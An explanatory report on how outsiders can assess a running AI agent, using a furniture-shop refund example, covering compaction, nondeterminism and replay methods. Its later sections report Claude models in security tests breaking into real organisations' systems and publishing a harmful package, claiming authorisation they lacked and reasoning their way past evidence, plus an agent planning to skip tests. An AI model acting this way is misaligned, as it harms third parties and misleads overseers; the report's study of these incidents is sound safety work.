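# Assessing a running AI system beyond its code and public documents

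## What is a running AI system, and what do outsiders usually see of it?

An AI system in use consists of a trained model and the software, instructions and stored information around it. Developers usually test the model before release, but once a company is using the system, its behaviour also depends on the tools it can use, the instructions the company wrote for it and what has happened since it started. Assessing a running system requires evidence of all this, which those who want to assess it, such as a regulator, a court or a customer with a complaint, often don't have.

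In a hypothetical example, an online furniture shop handed its customer email to an AI agent thirty days ago. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by using tools, with little human supervision. The shop rents the model from a large AI developer and the surrounding software from a second company, which sells a platform for building agents. The shop's own staff wrote the instructions. The agent works through the emails, looks up orders, pays refunds of up to 200 euros and keeps a file of notes for later use. On day thirty, a customer complains that the agent promised her a refund by email on day eleven and has now sent her another email saying that nobody promised her one.

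### The parts and who controls them

The agent is built around a large language model. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, determine how it responds to a given input. It takes in text and outputs text, and it retains nothing between calls, which is why the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as a stateless engine.

The scaffold supplies the rest. It is ordinary program code, which in the shop's case belongs to the platform company, and it runs in a loop. It combines the standing instructions, the relevant notes, the new email and the record of recent steps into one text and sends that to the model. If the model's output is a request to look up an order, the scaffold runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and sends it all back. The loop ends when the model produces a finished reply, and the next email starts it again. Definitions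 of "scaffold" vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also counts the tools, and *SIA* (2026) includes the standing instructions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the word only for the code, which is more useful when one company writes the code and another writes the instructions.

Those standing instructions are the system prompt. The shop's staff use it to set the tone, the refund limit and the cases that must go to a human. Changing its wording can alter the system's behaviour overnight while the weights stay the same. Ezell and colleagues recount that in May 2025, after a modification to its system prompt, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Routine maintenance can also involve large changes to the prompt. Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering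 for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that it deleted over 80% of the system prompt of its programming agent, Claude Code, for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests.

The agent acts through tools such as the order database, the payment system and outgoing mail. These tools also affect its behavior in less obvious ways. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that normally gives advice based on a customer's order history. When the database limits the number of requests, the agent cannot fetch the history and gives generic advice instead. Someone who tested the agent when few requests were coming in would therefore see different behavior from a customer who wrote in during a sale.

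The text in front of the model at a given step is its context. An agent's context grows with every email and lookup, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes the usual remedy, compaction, in which the model summarizes everything so far shortly before reaching the limit and continues from the summary. Claude Code also carries over the five files it used most recently. Choosing what to drop is difficult because a detail may turn out to matter only later. Compaction could well have dropped the promise of day eleven. A gentler method is to delete old tool results but keep the conversation intact. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) compares these two methods with a third, memory.

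Memory is information stored outside the weights and the context, which the scaffold can load in later sessions. The shop's agent keeps its memory in a plain text file. Users of Claude Code once had to save such notes themselves, but by July 2026 the product was saving them automatically, according to Anthropic. A deployer's agent may therefore act on a file that none of the deployer's staff has ever opened.

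The survey on self-improvement represents the agent at time *t* as a pair consisting of the weights θ*ₜ* and everything around them, Σ*ₜ* = (*pₜ*, *mₜ*, *Tₜ*, *gₜ*), where *p* stands for the prompts, *m* for memory, *T* for the tools and *g* for further control logic such as safety limits. The agent's behaviour depends on θ and Σ together. The subscript *t* shows that each part can change over time, so two accurate descriptions of the shop's agent written a week apart may differ in any of them.

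| Part | In the shop's agent | Who controls it | How often it changes | What outsiders normally see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A rented language model | The model developer | With each new version | The model's answers; the weights themselves only if the developer releases them |
| Scaffold | The platform's code | The platform company | With software updates | Usually nothing; sometimes the source code |
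| System prompt | Tone, refund limit, cases for a human | The shop, often within the platform's template | Whenever staff edit it | Usually nothing |
| Tools | Order database, payments, email | The shop, plus the firms that run the services | Occasionally; the data behind them, constantly | Their effects, such as a refund |
| Context | Emails, lookups, the model's own earlier output | Nobody fully: the scaffold assembles it from many sources | At every step | Each customer's own emails |
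| Memory file | Notes on customers and cases | The agent adds to it; the shop can edit it | Daily or more often | Nothing |

The best evidence for the last column comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. Twenty-three were fully closed at the product level, and seven had public framework code. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. Ten agents displayed a detailed trace of their actions together with the model's reasoning, and six displayed a summary of the reasoning. These displays are mostly for the customer who runs the agent. For many business agents, the researchers could not tell from public sources whether anyone can monitor individual runs.

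The companies involved do not see everything either. Staufer and colleagues examined HubSpot's Breeze, which, much like the shop's platform, lets businesses build agents by filling in templates. HubSpot cannot foresee every setting in which a business will use its agent, and the business cannot inspect the underlying model. The shop in the example likewise cannot inspect a large part of its own system.

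### Model, product and instance

People use "the AI" to mean at least three things. The model is the weights and the architecture needed to run them. Nearly all of the 30 agents in the index ran on models from just three families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so the shop uses the same model as millions of other people. The product is a model configured with a particular scaffold, system prompt and tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters.

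Regulators and standards bodies use "AI system" for what this report calls the product, and they have been inconsistent about where the model ends. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and policy documents. It proposes that trained parameters and their architecture belong to the model and everything else belongs to the system. Under this definition, a system prompt is part of the system, but a small trained add-on that adjusts a model for a special purpose is part of the model, even if another company made the add-on. The distinction matters in court. In 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of the companion app AlienChat over obscene material. It found them at fault, rather than the underlying model, because components they had added elicited the output.

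An instance is one running copy of a product, with its own history. Suppose the shop had started a second copy for its French customers on the same day. After thirty days, the two copies would have met different people, stored different notes and paid out different refunds, but they would still be one product, and a description of that product would fit both. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, compare this to aviation, where a tail number identifies a single Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance and incident history. They define an instance by the loading of the system for a user and the interactions that follow. The simplest example is a single chat session. The user may also be a group or another program, so the shop's thirty-day run counts as one instance too.

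If the shop duplicates its agent on day twenty to handle a second queue, Chan and colleagues would treat the duplicate as a new instance but consider linking its record to the original's, because the first twenty days still affect what it does. A change of model mid-run is harder to classify. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people converse with a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversational memory, and on his view the thread can pass from one model to another. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) instead counts a separate individual for each model. Their dispute is about minds, but for someone investigating a broken promise it seems more practical to follow the thread, because the notes and commitments survive the switch, and to record which model was running when.

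### Where an instance's past is stored

The weights of the shop's model have not changed after thirty days of email. The OECD's explanation of its definition of an AI system, which Sun and colleagues take as their starting point, states that a model's parameters usually remain fixed after deployment. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that praise in a chat doesn't change the weights either; developers train models in large blocks beforehand. In March 2026 the researchers Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik treated this as a basic defect of current AI, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*.

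An instance's past must therefore be stored elsewhere. Some of it is in the context, in full or as a summary, and some is in the memory file. The rest is in the outside world, as money in customers' accounts, cancelled orders, and an email from day eleven in somebody's inbox. All of it can reach the model again, for instance when a lookup returns an order that the agent itself marked as refunded. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) makes the same point about conversation, where a model's earlier outputs become inputs that can help or hinder its later ones.

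A few systems do change their weights in use. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, trains its Composer model on users' interactions with it and can produce a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) every five hours. At that rate, a thirty-day run could pass through 144 versions of the model under one name. The weights then hold traces of many users' interactions blended together, not the history of one instance. It is unclear whether the practice will spread. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes a competing bet at the large developers that a system with a long enough context could hold months of experience on the job and never need to update its weights.

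### Transcripts, chains of thought and system cards

A transcript records the inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results of one run so that somebody can reconstruct what happened. Ezell and colleagues recommend separate logs for each component, since a transcript of the model alone would not show, for example, that the scaffold had cut off half of an error message before the model received it.

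Many models also produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that precedes an answer or an action. Developers train models to do this because it improves results on hard problems. It can also give investigators a clue to why an agent acted as it did. During one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, the chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping some of the software tests. But the text does not always match the computation that produced the action, so it is weaker evidence of why the agent acted than the tool calls are of what it did.

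A system card is a document that the developer publishes at release to report a model's tests, abilities and risks. OpenAI issued a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system card" with GPT-4. Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7, as the products grew to include more than a model. Only four of the 30 agents in the index had a card about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The shop's platform would most likely have no such card, and its model's card would have been published before the first customer email arrived.

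### External assessors and their three questions

An external assessor is a person or body outside the developer and the deployer that examines a system and reports on it. Some are government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute, which jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Others are non-profit evaluators or commercial auditors. One auditor, PacketLabs, tested the security of HubSpot's agents, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. Academics also assess systems, and they produced the agent index. Outside scrutiny is still rare, or at least rarely public. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for three of their 30 agents and no information either way for 23.

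The access these assessors need depends on the question they are asked to answer, and people often confuse three questions. One is what a model can do, such as whether the shop's model, with good tools and many attempts, could break into a database or write fraudulent emails that fool people. Testers can study this with the model and their own scaffold, and the shop's thirty days are irrelevant.

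Describing how a deployed system tends to behave means measuring how often it does particular things. An assessor might want to know, for example, how often the shop's product promises refunds that the rules forbid. Finding out requires running many cases with the real system prompt and tools because, as Staufer and colleagues argue, safety-relevant behaviour arises from planning, tools and memory as well as from the model's abilities.

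The customer's complaint is about what a particular instance did. Assessing it requires knowing whether the agent promised her a refund on day eleven, and what was in its context when it denied this on day thirty. Running new trials can't answer these questions. The answers, if they still exist, are in the transcripts of those two days, the memory file as it was at the time, and the summaries made in between. The customer has two emails. The shop has its mailbox and payment records, the platform company may have the scaffold's logs, and the model developer may have kept copies of the model's inputs and outputs.

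## Why can code and weights not tell you what an instance has done?

Suppose the furniture shop's customer goes to court, and the judge orders the platform company to hand over the scaffold's source code and the model developer to hand over the weights. An expert with enough hardware could run the agent and study it for months, but she still could not say whether it promised a refund on day eleven. Code and weights describe how the agent gets from one step to the next, and they are consistent with either answer.

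### The agent as a process

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe an agent as a state that changes in rounds, and their running example also handles refunds. In a simplified form of their notation, the instance has a context *Kₜ* and a memory *Mₜ* at step *t*. The model draws an action *aₜ*, such as looking up an order or sending an email, from a probability distribution:

*aₜ* ~ π( · | *Kₜ*, *Mₜ*)

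The outside world responds with an event *eₜ*, such as a database result or the next customer's email. An update rule *U* turns the old memory and the new events into the next memory:

*Mₜ₊₁* = *U*(*Mₜ*, *aₜ*, *eₜ*)

The scaffold assembles the next context from this memory and the latest events, and the loop repeats. The weights and a few settings in the code determine π. The code also determines most of *U*. The model supplies the rest by writing the notes and summaries, whose content also depends partly on chance.

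To work out the path an instance took, the expert would also need its starting memory, every event and the result of every draw, none of which is in the code or the weights. The events depended on what customers wrote in their emails and what the order database contained that afternoon. The draws came from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output depends on its internal state at the time.

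Hydari and Iqbal work through a single draw with invented numbers. The model gives each option *i* a score *zᵢ*, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

*T* is the temperature, which the operator sets. The lower it is, the more the probability concentrates on the option with the highest score. At *T* = 1, the agent responds to a refund request by looking up the order 63.7% of the time and refuses outright 1.9% of the time.

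Suppose two copies of the shop's agent start with the same code and weights and with empty memory files, and both receive this request. Copy A happens to ask a clarifying question. The customer's reply mentions two earlier refunds, and A stores a note that repeat claims are common this month and may be abuse. Copy B happens to look up the order, pays the refund and stores nothing. Suppose also that whenever A's note is in the context, it raises the score for refusing from −1.0 to 2.5.

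| Action | Score without the note | Probability for copy B | Score with the note | Probability for copy A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 63.7% | 2.5 | 39.4% |
| Pass the case to a human | 1.35 | 20.2% | 1.35 | 12.5% |
| Ask a question | 1.0 | 14.2% | 1.0 | 8.8% |
| Refuse | −1.0 | 1.9% | 2.5 | 39.4% |

Over the next hundred such requests, copy A would refuse about 39 and copy B about 2. The expert could calculate both refusal rates from the code and weights, but she would need the memory files to know which rate applies to which copy. If a staff member deleted the note on day twenty-nine, the two copies' memory files would also be the same.

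### How the past drops out of the present state

Overwriting a record can make different histories look the same. An order that the agent first marked "refund promised" and later marked "closed" ends up with the same entry as an order it only ever marked "closed". Compaction does this on a larger scale. *KVMem* (2026) shows that two different histories, *H₁* and *H₂*, can produce the same summary, written *C*(*H₁*) = *C*(*H₂*), where *C* is the compaction step. If a question has different answers for the two histories, nobody can answer it from the summary.

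Many different histories can share the same summary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), there are 50,000^100,000 (about 10^469,897) possible histories of 100,000 tokens, but only 50,000^500 (about 10^2,349) possible summaries of 500 tokens. On average, each summary corresponds to more than 10^467,000 histories.

Nearly all of those histories are gibberish, so it is fairer to compare how much information the history and the summary contain. A 500-token summary can carry at most 500 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 7,805 bits, enough to answer 7,805 independent yes-or-no questions. If each token of the history carried one bit of information, a 100,000-token history would contain 100,000 bits, and the summary would lose at least 92% of them. Longer histories lose a larger share, because summaries hardly grow with their input. *Parallel Context Compaction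 for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that summary length stayed essentially constant as the input grew, across four models.

In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) formalised this kind of counting as a theorem. They compare compaction to a game in which Alice reads the history and sends Bob one message before he receives a question about it. The shortest summary that allows a set of questions to be answered within a given error is exactly as long as the shortest message that would let Bob answer them within that error. The lower limits on length depend on how much information the summary must hold, so a more capable reader cannot get around them. Suppose the shop has 100,000 customers and its agent has promised refunds to 1,000 of them. A complete list takes about 8,070 bits, so a 500-token summary could not reliably record who received a promise,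 even if it contained nothing else.

Actual summaries are much worse than these limits require. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a set of 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether a particular item was in the set. After compaction, the error rate was close to random guessing. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for testing whether an item is in a set, did far better at the same size. A control experiment showed that the errors came from the compaction.

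The details that are kept depend largely on the model's instructions. *RECAP* (2026) instructs the model to write a handoff note for another agent, with progress, key decisions, important constraints and next steps. The scaffold then keeps the original task, this note and the latest exchange, and removes everything else, including the previous summary. The note helps the agent continue working, but the model decides whether a promise to one customer counts as a key decision.

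*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured such losses in programming agents. The agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access, and the rules appeared only in the first message. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, although the model was told to preserve constraints when summarizing. Someone who inspected an agent's context late in a run could easily conclude that it had never been given the rules. The loss varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Both are now several versions old, and the researchers think newer models may write better summaries.

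They also examined 44 real programming sessions, in which the next summary dropped 19% of the users' 269 constraints. The summaries lost 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but 37% of the instructions on what to leave alone. This is probably because the agent's files show what it is building, while a prohibition often exists only in the conversation. An assessor should therefore expect an agent's present state to preserve its products better than its instructions. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that nobody can detect a summary's gaps and mistakes from the compacted context alone.

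The full history, including the evidence about day eleven, may still exist in storage if the platform company kept it. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that agents often save the whole transcript but work from a summary, because consulting everything at each query would be slow and expensive. At July 2026 prices, having Claude Fable 5 condense an 800,000-token history into 100,000 tokens would cost about $13 and take about 26 minutes.

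A model's internal state can reveal the text in its current context, but not the history that the scaffold has already discarded. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for standard language models, two different input texts almost surely produce different internal states. The exceptions require unusual choices of parameters or deliberate steps such as rounding the numbers more coarsely. Billions of comparisons on six models turned up no collision. Their algorithm reconstructs the exact input from the internal numbers that the model computes for each token. If somebody had saved those numbers on day thirty, an expert could recover the whole context of that moment, word for word, but it would contain the summary and not the emails that the summary had replaced.

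### Why running the agent again is not enough

Chance alone makes it unlikely that an agent restarted from the same code and weights, and sent the same emails, would repeat exactly what an earlier instance did. If that instance took the most likely action at each of 20 steps, with a probability of 63.7% each time, a rerun would take the same 20 actions about once in 8,300 attempts (0.637²⁰). Saving the seed, the random number generator's starting value, helps only if everything else is also the same. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which sets out a replay method for agents in finance, warns that a seed does not guarantee that a remote service will return the same output again.

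The outside world has also changed since the original run. The order from day eleven now has a different status, web pages have been updated, and a rerun with live tools would send customers new emails and pay some refunds twice. *Replayable Financial Agents* distinguishes such a live rerun from a controlled replay, in which the experimenter freezes the environment or supplies the tools' responses. Recorded responses work only while the agent makes the same tool calls as before. If it looks up a different order, the experimenter has to decide what the database would have returned.

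Even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most likely token, repeated runs can differ. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which describes a test that sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model with 235 billion parameters at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most frequent one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

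The cause is how computers round. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because it rounds the 0.1 away. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and all later text builds on that choice. What the shop's agent wrote on day eleven may therefore have depended on how busy the developer's servers were at that moment.

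The researchers then replaced the routines responsible with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 with some improvements.

Other engineers have since reduced this slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) added the method to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown there at about 34%. Operators might still hesitate, because in one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a reproducible answer cut the output of its whole batch by 56%. *LLM-42* instead generates text the fast way, checks it and redoes any part that fails. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the shapes of the computations constant, and handled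 15% to 324% more work than the original method. *Vosti* (2026) adds that fixing the arithmetic is not enough if the software that schedules requests and reuses earlier computations can still alter what reaches the chip. *Reproducible by Seed?* (November 2026) lists six such schemes for language models.

Getting the model to repeat its output exactly thus looks like a solvable engineering problem. But exact repetition works only if the operator switched it on beforehand, and Thinking Machines notes that a different chip or software version may still change the numbers. The model also needs the same input to repeat an answer. To replay day eleven exactly, the expert would need that day's context, tool results and settings, and if she had those, she could simply read what the agent wrote. Without them, she could rerun the agent a thousand times to learn how often such an agent makes such promises,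 but she still couldn't tell whether this one had made them.

### Rice's theorem

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can know what a program will do. The theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, concerns properties of a program's behaviour rather than its wording. It states that for any non-trivial property of this kind, meaning one that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

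No checker can decide for every program whether it will ever order a refund above the shop's limit of 200 euros. Suppose one could. For any program *P*, we could write a new program that first runs *P* and then orders a refund of 300 euros. The new program breaks the limit exactly if *P* eventually finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any program finishes or runs forever, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

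The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but an expert can still analyse a particular one. If the scaffold's code checks every refund against a 200-euro limit before it calls the payment system, and there is no other route to the payment system, an expert can prove that the limit holds whatever the model outputs. The theorem also poorly describes the difficulty of analysing the model itself. A model performs a limited number of operations for each token and accepts a limited amount of text, so one could in principle test every possible input, but there are far too many to do so in practice.

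The theorem is irrelevant to the customer's complaint because it concerns what a program would do on all possible inputs. Even an oracle that answered every such question would not reveal which inputs arrived on day eleven.

### Source code and accountability

The law review article *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016; final version 2017) made a similar argument before companies deployed agents. It argued that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair, disputing the common view that transparency would make automated decisions about visas, loans or tax audits accountable.

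Publishing a system's code is insufficient partly because even experts often struggle to predict from the source what a program will do. If the system learned its rule from data, the code shows the learning method but not the rule. Another reason, more relevant to agents, is that however much an agency publishes, people can still wonder whether it used the published rule in their own case, especially where chance plays a part. A program for a visa lottery picks new winners every time it runs, so reading it cannot show that last year's winners came from an honest draw.

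Disclosure is often unnecessary because cryptography offers other kinds of proof. Before making any decisions, an agency can publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its rule without revealing it. Later it can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that this rule produced a certain decision, while still keeping the rule secret. Kroll and colleagues call the goal procedural regularity, meaning that every decision follows one announced set of rules, consistently applied. They concede that this doesn't make the rules good, and that such tools are far more powerful when designers build them in from the start.

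Much of this also applies to agents. A developer who releases the weights partly answers the complaint about learned rules, since the weights contain what the model learned. The doubt about the individual case remains, and it is greater than with a visa. An applicant knows roughly what she put on her form, but the input to the shop's agent on day thirty included whatever a month of other people's emails had left in its context and notes. The customer again doesn't need disclosure, because an authentic copy of the email from day eleven would settle whether the agent made the promise, and a court could read it without seeing the source code.

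### Two objections

The model itself has no history, because its weights are the same on day thirty as on day one and it retains nothing between calls. A critic might therefore argue that there is no history to look for. The argument is even stronger because, in the process described above, the past affects the agent's next action only through the current context, the memory and the state of the outside world. A complete copy of all three, together with the code and weights, would be as good as a full history for predicting what the agent will do next.

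But the complaint is about the instance, which includes the context and memory, and these do change. Predicting what an instance will do is also different from establishing what it did. Many histories lead to the same state, so someone with a copy of the state on day thirty could predict day thirty-one perfectly and still be unable to learn from it what happened on day eleven.

Code and weights do reveal a great deal. The scaffold's code shows which tools the agent can call and with what permissions, whether it has a memory, and when compaction starts. These facts limit what the agent could have done. If it had no access to the payment system, an investigator can conclude without a log that it paid no refunds. The code also shows what the scaffold records and where, which is probably the most useful thing an investigator can learn from it.

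With the weights, an assessor can run the model on any context and see how it responds, which can even yield evidence about the past. Suppose she reconstructs the exchange of day thirty in two versions, one with the promise in the context and one without it. If the model denies the promise in 1% of trials with the first version and in 40% with the second, the denial that the customer actually received favours the second by 40 to 1. That is good evidence that the promise was not in the model's context when it wrote to the customer. The experiment cannot show whether the agent never made a promise or made one that a later summary left out.

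## How much does an instance's history change its behaviour?

Researchers can also measure how far an instance's past affects its next action by running the model on two versions of its context, as with the shop's denial on day thirty. Anthropic published many experiments of this kind in September 2026, and other researchers have run similar ones on stored memory and long conversations. The effects ranged from very large to undetectable, depending on the model and what the history contained.

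### Four incidents and two methods

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the case that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

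Anthropic found these incidents by searching its transcripts and studied three of them in depth. One method was resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after an edit, and see what it does next. In the notation of the refund example, *K* is the original context, *K′* the edited one and *a* the harmful action. Repeated runs estimate π(*a* | *K*) and π(*a* | *K′*), and the difference is the effect of the edit. The weights are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. Another language model grades each continuation. If a continuation is longer than one turn, a Claude model writes the tools' responses.

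Those invented responses, like the edits, never match the original environment perfectly, and the model may behave differently as a result. Anthropic also points out that a replay starts in the middle of a run. If the transcript already contains harmful steps, the model may be continuing them, and the replay doesn't show how often a new instance would have started taking them.

The other method was follow-up questioning. The researchers cut the transcript at some point, inserted a question as if a person had interrupted, and sampled the model's answers, leaving the original run unchanged. The wording of the question affects the answer, which is a weakness of this method. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes in 75% of samples. When then asked who had granted the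 authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, it conceded every time that it had none.

Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, because a badly calibrated grader would distort both conditions in much the same way. It also trusts the models' reasoning and answers more than resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But resampling seems better for measuring the influence of history, because it records the model's behaviour instead of relying on the model's account of itself.

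### The same evidence with and without the history

Mythos 5 came across plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic showed each tool output from the run, on its own, to separate instances of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. In its chain of thought during the run, Mythos 5 clearly judged only three outputs (about 1%) to be from real systems, described 72% as part of the simulation, and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

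The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the separate instances had to answer the question, while the running instance could skip it. But the model could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, and something in the running instance's context kept it from doing so.

For a fairer comparison over time, Anthropic asked follow-up questions at many points in the run about whether the model's actions might affect real systems. At about action 70 of 1,881, shortly after the model had committed to publishing the package, about 88% of the answers acknowledged a possible real-world impact. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and to nearly zero after the first compaction, at about action 870. After the second compaction, at about action 1,690, it jumped to about 40% and then settled around 30%. One possible reason is that the second summary dropped some of the earlier arguments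 that the environment was simulated. An investigator who interviewed this instance at action 1,000 would therefore have heard almost no acknowledgement of a possible real-world impact, but at action 1,700 would have heard it in a third of the answers or more.

The intended audience also affected the answers. The share acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that no operator would read.

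Recent history had its clearest effect when Anthropic inserted a reminder, near points where the model had taken harmful actions, that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in none of the replays without the reminder and in 90% of those where the reminder was the last thing in the context. That rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. All of the Mythos 5 figures come from replays of a single run, so they are less reliable for other histories.

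### When statements and actions came apart

Anthropic also added signs that the target was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details, at action 67, when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote in its chain of thought that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. An assessor who looked only at the model's statements would have concluded that the new evidence had a large effect.

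The model did change its actions when one line in a tool output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. It then never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Questioning the model had less effect. When it had admitted that harm was possible and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

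These results led Anthropic to withdraw its first explanation. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had stated that Claude believed the systems it initially encountered were part of the simulation, and had therefore classed the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in the model's own conduct). In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic also tried to read Mythos 5's beliefs from its internal activity, but found only weak hints of unspoken doubts.

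The July report had also described, with some optimism, a run in which an internal research model, the newest of the three it covered, recognised that its target was a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If the chance of stopping were the same and independent for every further ten actions, the model would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely, and Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The original transcript, which shows one instance stopping, was therefore poor evidence that the model tends to stop.

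### Other models with the same history

Different parts of the context mattered in different runs. Opus 4.7 had already written that its target was real, so a record showing that the company had existed for years hardly changed its behaviour. It engaged with the company's system in 67% of replays with the record and 69% without it. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of that was harmless reading. A firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

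Anthropic then gave the histories of these runs to newer models, so the context stayed the same while the weights changed. The table shows how often each model declined to take the harmful step on its next turn.

| Model that continues the run | Mythos 5's run | Research model's run | Opus 4.7's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that produced the run | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | About 48% |
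| Claude Mythos 5.1 | About 85% | About 75% | About 82% |

Mythos 5.1 resisted all three histories fairly well. Opus 5 resisted one completely and another hardly at all, so a good result with one history doesn't guarantee a good result with another. The test is a little artificial, because each newer model continued for only one turn a series of actions that another model had chosen.

Anthropic built a simulated security exercise with no permitted solution to see what the models would do from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The details of Mythos 5's original run were apparently not needed to produce such behaviour, since new instances in a similar situation usually behaved the same way. But an automated auditor was trying to provoke them, which probably raised the rates. In every harmful run, the model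 also correctly treated the situation as fake in some way.

### Drift in long conversations and work sessions

Ordinary conversations can also change how a model behaves. Developers train their models to act as a helpful assistant, and researchers call a gradual departure from this character persona drift. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured it inside three open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. They had each model answer questions as itself and in up to 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and recorded the internal numbers, or activations, behind the answers. The axis is the difference between two averages:

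*v* = (average activation as the assistant) − (average activation in the other roles)

Projecting the activations of a later answer onto *v* shows how close the model still is to its usual character.

Simulated users then held conversations of up to 15 turns with the models, 100 on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with programming or writing. They drifted far from it when users talked about emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed them on the nature of AI. This happened with all three models, whichever of three other models played the user.

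The latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on that message and much less on the model's previous position. The user's message also depends on the earlier conversation, so the two influences are hard to separate fully. Still, a practical question would probably bring a drifting model most of the way back. The drift can matter before then. In a separate test on one of the models, the further an answer was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model complied with a harmful request on the next turn (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52).

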